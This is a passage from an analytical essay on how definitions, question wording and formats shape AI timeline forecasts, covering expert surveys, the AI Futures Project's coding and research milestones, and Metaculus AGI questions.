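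If respondents weighed each definition carefully, harder targets would get later dates. Harder targets did get later dates within the 2018 survey, where the same people considered 90% and 99% of tasks, but they often don't across different surveys. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a study of American public opinion, found something similar among non-experts, with two samples giving similar dates under different definitions. The researchers doubted that definitions explained the larger differences between groups. Many people may be reporting how soon they expect very capable AI, with little attention to the exact definition.

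Katja Grace ran another edition of the survey in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were “coming soon”, but they don't appear to be out yet. The 2023 answers are so far the latest in the series, and some now look wrong. Respondents gave a median of 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced its proof of one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

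AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey defined HLMI differently again, as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the survey's median date as 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey had 421 respondents, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and many were fairly junior. Because both the definition and the respondents differ, the 2030 date is not directly comparable with the 2023 survey's 2047, even though both are presented as forecasts of HLMI.

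### Every task or every occupation

The best evidence about wording comes from within the Grace surveys, where respondents came from one population and answered at the same time. In 2023, respondents received a question about either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL) at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

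HLMI and FAOL look nearly equivalent because an occupation is made up of tasks. A judge, for example, reads filings, questions lawyers, applies the law and writes opinions. If machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, they can do each of these, and combining them into a working day is arguably a task too. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, or at least to make it easy to achieve. Both questions also came with the same reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption.

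Earlier surveys found even larger gaps than the 69 years in 2023, with 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. At the 10% mark, the 2023 gap was only ten years (2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL), but the proportions were similar. Counting from 2023, respondents gave HLMI 4 years and FAOL 14 for a 10% chance, and 24 and 93 years for a 50% chance. Asking about occupations therefore made the forecast 3.5 times as long at the 10% mark and nearly four times as long at the 50% mark.

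Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. They point to one possible cause, which is that different questions come before the two definitions. The 2024 preprint gave two more, based on their experience testing the questions. Respondents might think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they might answer about adoption despite being told not to. The version published in 2025 leaves these two out. Each explanation can be roughly checked against other answers in the surveys.

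Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue “without major negative disruption”. People asked about FAOL could allow for a war or a collapse in research, which would make their dates later. But this could explain the gap only if they thought disruption extremely likely. The HLMI forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it should be roughly 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is only 10%. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, disruption would have to prevent or delay it in about two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by 2037. It's hard to believe that many researchers expected that much disruption.

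Some respondents probably confused feasibility with adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy in which nobody works, and even Sarma and colleagues read it that way. But adoption would have to be extremely slow to account for 69 years. Even electric power, the slow case in the first section, paid off in American factories within about four decades.

Physical work fits the evidence less well as an explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. If their main doubt had been whether machines could do physical work, they would have named jobs like plumber and electrician. The most common category was instead computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, some of whom work with their hands, came third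 with 56.

These answers suggest that the order of the questions is a better explanation. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. When they were finally asked about full automation, they had just been thinking about the hardest cases. People in the HLMI group weren't asked these earlier questions, and may have pictured typical tasks and paid little attention to the word “every”.

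The 2016 results support this. Grace and colleagues broke down the answers by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but to do an AI researcher's job only in 109. Those who had studied in North America gave 74 and 124 years. Taken literally, these answers contradict each other, because AI research consists of tasks. But respondents expected machines to be able to do some jobs much sooner, including driving trucks in 10 to 13 years, retail sales in 10 to 20 and surgery in 31 to 46. The long delays appeared for jobs that researchers found hard to imagine a machine doing, including their own. The samples were small, and different people answered about tasks and jobs, so these figures are only suggestive.

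The surveys can't isolate the effect of question order, because everyone in the FAOL group answered questions about individual jobs first. A future survey could ask half of the HLMI group those same questions first. If their dates moved toward 2116, the definitions would explain little of the gap.

A third method in the 2023 survey gives some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The check is crude because it ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, while HLMI depends on the slowest area.

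The choice of question changes the apparent trend as well as the date. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the FAOL forecast moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164. Someone who saw only the FAOL forecasts could conclude that researchers had become far more skeptical, even though their HLMI forecast had barely changed. Between 2022 and 2023, both forecasts moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. The three surveys together suggest that researchers' timelines shortened after ChatGPT appeared, but the size of the change depends on the question. The FAOL figures for 2016 and 2022 come from only 97 and 202 people, so part of their movement may be noise.

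### Years or probabilities

The format of a question affects the forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Since 2016 the Grace surveys have asked half of the respondents for the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, a format called fixed probabilities. They have asked the other half for the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, a format called fixed years.

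A consistent forecaster who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer “20 years” when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance, and “50%” when asked for the chance within 20 years. In 2023, however, people who named years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while people who named probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The published date gives both halves equal weight because nobody knows which format produces more accurate forecasts. Zhang and colleagues also found that asking for years, known as the fixed-probabilities format, produced timelines 57% shorter in their analysis.

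Question format complicates comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format and got a date of 2040. The half of the 2023 respondents who answered in that format also gave 2040, although they were asked a decade later and about a much harder version of HLMI. The surveys pooled their answers differently, so the match is partly luck. Still, the apparent seven-year shift in experts' dates, from 2040 to 2047 in the headline figures, disappears when we compare only answers in the same format.

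The method of pooling answers has a smaller effect. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability curves from their 2016 survey, and the average reached 50% in 2061. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the numbers that determine each curve's shape and scale, and got 2058 from the same survey. They preferred this method partly because extreme answers affect it less.

| What differed | Dates for a 50% chance | Gap |
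|---|---|---|
| every task or every occupation, 2023 | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| region of first degree, HLMI, 2016 | Asia 2046, North America 2090 | 44 years |
| question format, HLMI, 2023 | 2040 and 2057 | 17 years |
| year of survey, HLMI | 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 | 13 years |
| pooling method, HLMI, 2016 | 2058 and 2061 | 3 years |

The regional gap had shrunk by 2023, when respondents who had studied in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than other respondents did. But the 2016 figure shows how far a survey's date could move if the mix of respondents changed, even if no one changed their mind.

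The format effect is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, the result that drew most attention, but it doesn't explain that shift. Both surveys used the same definitions and both formats, so the effects of definition and format largely cancel out in a comparison. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined date from 2022. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes under constant wording than of when HLMI will arrive.

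### LEAP's question about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI in April and May 2026. The survey's definition, described in the first section, avoids many of the older problems. But the footnote in the article about the results sets a different standard, requiring a commercial system to outperform the best humans at the great majority of non-physical tasks.

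A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that beats 95% of the professionals in every office job but loses to the very best could be AGI by the main definition but not by the footnote's. One that beats the best humans at almost everything, but is very bad at one occupation, such as air traffic control, or costs ten times as much as a human, could meet the footnote's definition but not the main one. The main text lays out the question to the panel in detail, so panelists probably used its definition, but a reader who quotes the footnote will attach 2050 to a different event.

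Panelists forecast the result of a vote. They gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The vote settles who decides whether AGI exists, which most definitions leave open. But panelists therefore have to predict other people's opinions as well as progress in AI. Someone who expects a system to meet the definition in 2035 might answer 2040 because they think their colleagues will take five years to accept it. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that such delays are realistic.

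Because the definition uses 2025 performance as its standard, the target doesn't move as professionals get better tools, but the wording doesn't clearly fix the list of occupations. If a new kind of office job appears in 2035, panelists will have to decide whether AI must master it too, and there will be no 2025 performance to compare AI with.

The median expert's date of 2050 assumes that the vote happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the forecast by 0.8 removes that assumption:

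| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% about halfway between the last two rows, which gives the unconditional median of roughly 2057 cited in the first section. This figure is an estimate because it assumes a straight line between two published points, and because the expert with the median probability may not be the expert with the median year. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall median must also be later than 2047.

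Other surveys differ in how they treat people who think the event will never happen. Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who ticked "never", 7 of 170 people for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, so those respondents still make the combined date later. The LEAP date most comparable to the 2047 date for HLMI is therefore the overall one, about 2057, although the HLMI date assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science.

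LEAP's target leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as people, so it should arrive well before HLMI. Yet its date is about ten years later, even though the LEAP survey came after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The vote and the choice of experts may each explain some of this gap.

The panel's forecasts also vary with the event they are asked about. In the same survey, experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI will reach one of the top two levels on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. Those levels contain agriculture and the rise of humans. The AGI forecast implies only about a 22% chance that the panel will have recognized AGI by then. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, so the difference could partly reflect how the institute summarized the answers. But many of these experts seem to think AI could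 transform the world before it can beat strong professionals in every office job.

### An old definition with new dates

Even experienced analysts confuse these definitions, as Sarma and colleagues did in their 2026 report for RAND. Their summary correctly defines HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, and gives the 2047 date from the 2023 survey. Their chapter on definitions then uses Müller and Bostrom's version, which requires machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The chapter on forecasting methods repeats the 2047 date and the 13-year shift, but when it explains the 69-year gap, it attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording to the HLMI question in the Grace survey.

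Researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date by which machines would outperform human workers at everything, at lower cost. Anyone who relies on these chapters will instead conclude that the researchers expected machines to match typical workers in most professions by then, a wording no one in the survey saw. They would presumably have given an earlier date for that easier target, so the mistake makes them seem to expect slower progress than they did.

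The wrong definition also makes the 69-year gap look like an ordinary difference in difficulty, whereas Sarma and colleagues present it as an example of how much framing can matter. Matching a typical person in most professions is plainly easier than automating every occupation, so nobody would be surprised if it came decades sooner.

The error may have come from how RAND produced the report. Language models wrote most of the text, and human researchers checked and revised it. The researchers say that conflating distinct concepts was one of the recurring faults they had to correct in the drafts. This instance was easy to miss because both definitions have the same name and every date is accurate.

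## Transformative AI and the milestones in forecasting models

A survey respondent can name a year for HLMI without saying how AI will get there. People who build forecasting models have to choose a target they can calculate from something measurable, such as computing power or test scores, and those targets have changed a lot since 2016. Early models forecast a turning point in world history, while one of the best-known current models starts with the date when AI could replace the programmers at an AI company.

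### Why Karnofsky chose impact over AGI

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 while explaining why Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a priority. The grantmaker compares causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, so he asked whether AI could match the most significant developments in history. He compared its potential impact to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions and set aside whether a machine's mind resembles a person's.

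He found AGI, HLMI and superintelligence too restrictive because they leave out systems that could transform the world with only a few superhuman abilities. The risks of such systems could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but would have had to give a lower probability under a narrower definition. His estimate rested partly on his view that there are many routes to transformative AI, most of which don't require copying everything a human brain does.

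*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also criticizes the older terms for implying that only human-like or very general systems deserve much concern. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already avoided that assumption by discussing, in purely economic terms, machines that could take over any human function in an organization.

Other writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes, so Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" of the change it meant, compared with what others call a "4th industrial revolution".

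### Turning a revolution into something measurable

Nobody can calculate the date of a historical transition directly, so forecasters chose different stand-ins for it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential early model in 2020. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes her method, which is known as biological anchors:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain.
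2. Forecast how much computation developers will be able to use, and count better algorithms as if they were extra computation. The total is called effective compute.
3. Find the year when effective compute reaches the required amount.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. She defined it as AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's, but her calculation gives the date when somebody could train a sufficiently capable system. She assumed that such a system would have that impact. The AI Futures Project's summary blurs this distinction by calling her target AGI in the main text and explaining only in a footnote that it was transformative AI.

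In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three years at 30%.

His later Full Takeoff Model instead divides the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating 100%. Each newly automated task speeds up research, which brings the next one sooner. With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The definition of AGI stayed the same, so this shift of roughly a decade comes from evidence about AI.

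In 2021, Karnofsky focused on a third stand-in for transformative AI, the automation of science, which was already one of the three routes in his 2016 definition. He called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. At the time, he gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, a figure that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project later quoted.

These targets could easily arrive years apart. An AI system that could do all of science would meet Karnofsky's test while still inside one laboratory, but the economy wouldn't grow ten times faster until people had built the factories and power plants to use its discoveries.

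### Milestones inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its main timeline forecasters are Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In their December 2025 model, they "basically abandon the term" AGI and forecast a series of narrower milestones, each with a headline definition and a more exact test in a footnote. In the model, an "AGI project" is a company's effort to build AGI.

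| Milestone | Headline definition | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | “can fully automate an AGI project’s coding work”, so that it takes the place of every human coder there | in a present-day project, ACs alone would be as productive as human coders without AI, using 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | “can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete” | chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff who all match the top researcher, on 1% of the computing power, and is also an AC |
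| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | “at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks” | with a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |

The tests for these milestones don't quite match their headline definitions. The Automated Coder (AC) test compares a project that has AI but no human coders with one that has human coders but no AI. A mixed team might beat both, so a company with an AC could have good reason to keep all its engineers, and outsiders would see no layoffs. The TED-AI test looks easier to pass than its headline definition suggests, because it refers to remote workers, most of whom are not the top experts in their fields.

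The model starts with coding because its main subject is how AI speeds up AI research. Automated coding is expected to accelerate research, and automated research to lead to much broader abilities. Coding also has a measured trend. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of software task (in human working time) that the system completes at a given success rate. The December model extends this trend to a level that is guessed to correspond to an Automated Coder, and allows for changes in investment and for AI's own contribution to research. The guess is very uncertain, and Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years.

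Cotra has moved in the same direction. She now works at METR, and in January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. In March she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), after METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

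### The Automated Coder's date in 2026

Changing milestones makes it harder to see whether a forecast has changed. To address this, the AI Futures Project ran its new model in December 2025 on the "superhuman coder" milestone from *AI 2027*. This milestone is more demanding than AC. It is equivalent to giving a project 30 copies of its best coder for each coder it has, all working 30 times faster. With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. Both runs used the same definition, so the difference of nearly five years comes entirely from the change in model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller speedup from AI before coding is fully automated.

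The Automated Coder then kept its name through two further updates in 2026. These are its authors' own median dates, after they adjusted the model's output by judgment:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

(The December post put Lifland at mid-2032, slightly later than the April post's account of it.)

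AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to coding agents improving faster than expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. That lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months on a simple exponential trend, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. The definition of AC didn't change, but its forecast date depended partly on a guess about which test result would satisfy that definition.

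The April post also described AC differently, as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This wording is closer to the December test than to the December headline, so it probably clarified the milestone without changing it.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added company revenue and coding uplift as ways to date the same milestone. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

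months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and would be 20 at AC, with a doubling time of 5 months. Those estimates put AC 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months away, in May 2028. His final date was earlier, partly because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development.

The main difficulty is measuring today's uplift. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date around May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Forecasters who agree on the definition and the trend can therefore be 20 months apart if they disagree about today's uplift.

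In August, the AI Futures Project also announced a change that the table doesn't show. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for instance. The forecasters had no common policy on this before. The assumption makes dates earlier for any forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown, so the August row may not be exactly comparable with the two above it.

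Forecasters also disagree substantially under a fixed definition. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same milestone and model, but their medians were more than two years apart. Lifland has attributed the biggest difference beyond the model's settings to “a pure vibes-level difference” about how soon coding agents will get there.

In November the headline milestone changed from AC to the harder Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo's forecast for SAR had moved at least a year earlier, from a 50% date of the end of 2028, but a reader could easily miss this because his headline year was 2027 in both August and November. Lifland's forecast moved further. Every SAR is also an AC under the December definition, so his AC date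 must have moved from January 2030 to 2027 or earlier in under three months.

The biggest reason for the update was a METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then used several simpler extrapolations alongside the old model, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

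Others find the update too large. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that much of the acceleration could come from extra computing power for experiments, and that staff overstate how much AI helps them.

### Headlines that join different milestones

News reports often call all of these milestones AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October that Kokotajlo had, in January, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

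AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, which is what the group means by AGI, as 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. The post had already corrected *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others for similar mistakes. These outlets had compared the most likely year given in *AI 2027* with a later median or model output, and had mistaken the model's default dates, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. The 2034 figure probably comes from those default dates, perhaps from the one for superintelligence. Voss's article was also months out of date, because Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts to earlier dates in both April and August.

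Mixing milestones can exaggerate an advance too. In April, Smith's AI-generated news item *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* used "AGI" in its headline for a forecast that its text correctly described as one for the Automated Coder (AC). A reader who had seen Kokotajlo's January forecast of AGI in December 2030, and who took the new mid-2028 date to mean AGI, would conclude that his AGI forecast was now two and a half years earlier. He had moved both AC and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The extra year is the time he expected between the two milestones.

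The forecasters' own records also mix different milestones. The AI Futures Project charts Kokotajlo's "AGI" medians since 2018, and the fastest drop is from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. The first figure is extrapolated from his forecast for HLMI, and the second is for a "point of no return". GPT-3 came out between the two dates, so he may well have changed his mind, but the chart can't show by how much. The accompanying post lists the source of each figure, so readers can find the mismatch. A later section covers the further problems of combining many people's forecasts in one chart.

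### Is impact the right thing to define?

The case for Karnofsky's approach is that people care about these dates because of AI's impact. A company could build an Automated Coder without much changing outside the software industry, while a system that falls short of every human-level definition could still transform medicine or warfare. Defining the milestone by impact also removes the need to choose which humans to compare AI with.

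People can confirm an impact only after it has happened. Karnofsky's route through science requires a technology that “ultimately becomes widely credited” with driving the transition, which historians would have to judge. Growth figures are available sooner, but they still describe a year that has already ended. Mowshowitz separates the arrival of a capability from its effect on the physical world and from the point after which human decisions no longer matter. If that last point came before the physical effects, a definition based on impact would give no warning.

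How much this matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues think workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as job losses, but safety and security measures should respond to capabilities. They suggest reassessing long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both conditions are much closer to AC and SAR than to an industrial revolution.

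Some measures of impact yield early dates. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing roughly fourfold annually, according to the AI Futures Project. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, on the scale of the world economy. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off.

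Capability milestones have a different weakness, in that they matter for the wider world only if they lead to larger changes. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. They expect that step to be slow because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. The METR report contains no evidence about how long it would take, so someone with this view could accept that a SAR will arrive in 2027 and still expect the transformation Karnofsky described to be decades away.

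Outsiders also can't easily tell when a company has reached one of these milestones, though they could ask its staff. Tadepalli cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. AC and SAR are defined by a similar trade, in which the company would give up all of its human coders or researchers to keep using AI. The survey compares two AI models, not AI with no AI, so the 40% doesn't show how close OpenAI is to either milestone. But a company could ask its staff about the exact trade in each definition every few months and publish the answers.

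## Forecasting questions with fixed test criteria

A forecasting platform scores people's forecasts once the answer is known, so it needs milestones that people outside the company developing the AI can confirm. It therefore replaces the concept of general AI with resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a question. On Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, each forecaster spreads probability over possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts and publishes a median date. When Metaculus settles a question, it gives more points to forecasters who put more probability near the true date.

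### The two Metaculus questions

In January 2020 the site opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). That August, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a harder target. Each question requires one system to meet four conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the type that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
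| Knowledge and language | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 90% on average in a large question set covering many fields |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
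| Human standard | easy for a typical college-educated person | possible for at least some people |

Both questions also require a "unified" system, which must be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game. A developer therefore can't qualify by combining four specialized programs.

One of the older web addresses for Metaculus's weak question contains the words "artificial general intelligence", so the site seems to have renamed the target. Someone who compares an early "AGI" forecast from Metaculus with a recent one may be comparing two different questions.

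The conditions can change too. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of Barnett's question called *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It also requires a score of at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test. That requirement is missing from the Metaculus text saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* in February 2026, so Metaculus appears to have relaxed the conditions.

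Barnett's question can be settled by a demonstration of a system that meets all four conditions, by a credible statement from its developers that it does, or by a majority vote of a committee made up of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" didn't settle the question, because he never said that GPT-6 Astra met these conditions. The official date will be the day the qualifying system and its capabilities were first described in public, even if the decision comes much later.

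### How the dates moved

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, counted three of the four weak conditions as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. Yet the median date had moved later over the previous year. The earliest dates below come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*.

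| Date of record | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Metaculus, Longterm Wiki |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

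*Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Mollick remarked in March that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. But Hadshar's figure, from a month before ChatGPT's release, suggests that the forecast date was about the same then, which is still surprising after more than three years of rapid progress.

Part of the swing in dates probably came from a change of mood about AI as a whole, not from the Atari game. The general question doesn't include the game, but its date also moved later by about three years during 2025. Kokotajlo also pushed back his AGI date that year, and his forecasts and both Metaculus dates have since moved earlier.

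The longer record is harder to explain that way. Between October 2022 and October 2026, the forecast date for general AI moved ten years earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved by about one year at most. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a date six years away can't move ten years closer. But in October 2026 the median forecast still put weakly general AI ten months away, when Astra was solving research-level mathematics problems and beating the human baseline at unfamiliar games.

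### What the weak date now measures

The video game Montezuma's Revenge was a sensible test to choose in 2020. The player has to find keys and avoid traps across many rooms, and few moves earn points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback.

The game alone doesn't seem to explain the date, though. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will be able to learn the game in under 30 minutes. In November 2025 the median answer was April 2026, about 18 months before the date for meeting all four conditions of the weak question. Only 62 people had answered, against about 1,700 for the weak question, and learning to play may demand less than exploring every room.

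Someone also has to attempt the test, and a lab has little to gain from an old Atari game. Mollick joked that the labs "could do the funniest thing right now", according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. In September 2026 a video appeared of Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge, but its author doubted that the run met the question's detailed criteria. The system must work from the screen image with the standard controls, and the 100-hour limit applies to play. A language model may also have been trained on walkthroughs of the game, which is unlikely to be what the question's writers meant by *learning* it.

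The video didn't settle the question. On October 26, Metaculus still showed a live forecast for it, although the same page marked other questions as resolved.

The Turing test may be the bigger obstacle. The Loebner Prize is defunct, so no system can win its silver medal, and someone has to decide which other tests are of the same type. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI* describes the silver standard as convincing judges that the human is the machine. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because past contestants had to answer trick questions, including Winograd schemas.

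On that reading, GPT-4.5's pass in five-minute chats is weak evidence, and the correct count may be two rather than Mollick's three. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one.

The SAT condition also requires that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which outsiders can't check for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Current models can easily do the mathematics, but a strict judge might disqualify all of them under this rule. News summaries of Mollick's post also misreported the 75th percentile as a score of 75%. Mollick gave his three ticks to three different models, but the question requires a single system to meet every condition. A recent model could presumably match all three results, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

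The middle half of the October forecast ran from September 23, 2026 to November 2029, so forecasters had put a quarter of their probability on dates at least a month in the past. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts. But because Metaculus backdates the answer, it is also reasonable to bet that an existing system qualifies and nobody has proved it yet. The September 2027 median therefore depends partly on AI progress, but also on whether someone will properly run the test on an old game and how a few administrators will rule.

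Other forecasts depend on this date. A related question on the site is how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median in October 2026 was 28. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the site's date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. A likely explanation for the order is that the criteria in Barnett's general AI question include a robot that builds model cars. Readers who go only by the names will conclude that forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive before general intelligence.

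### Settlement by judges

A forecasting question can also be resolved by asking someone whether AGI has arrived, rather than by a fixed test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade each other. Hadshar compares the tournament's AGI questions, which included both kinds.

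One question used fixed tests for "advanced AI" that were close to Barnett's, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The other asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| | Fixed tests, median date | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 45.5% | 85% |

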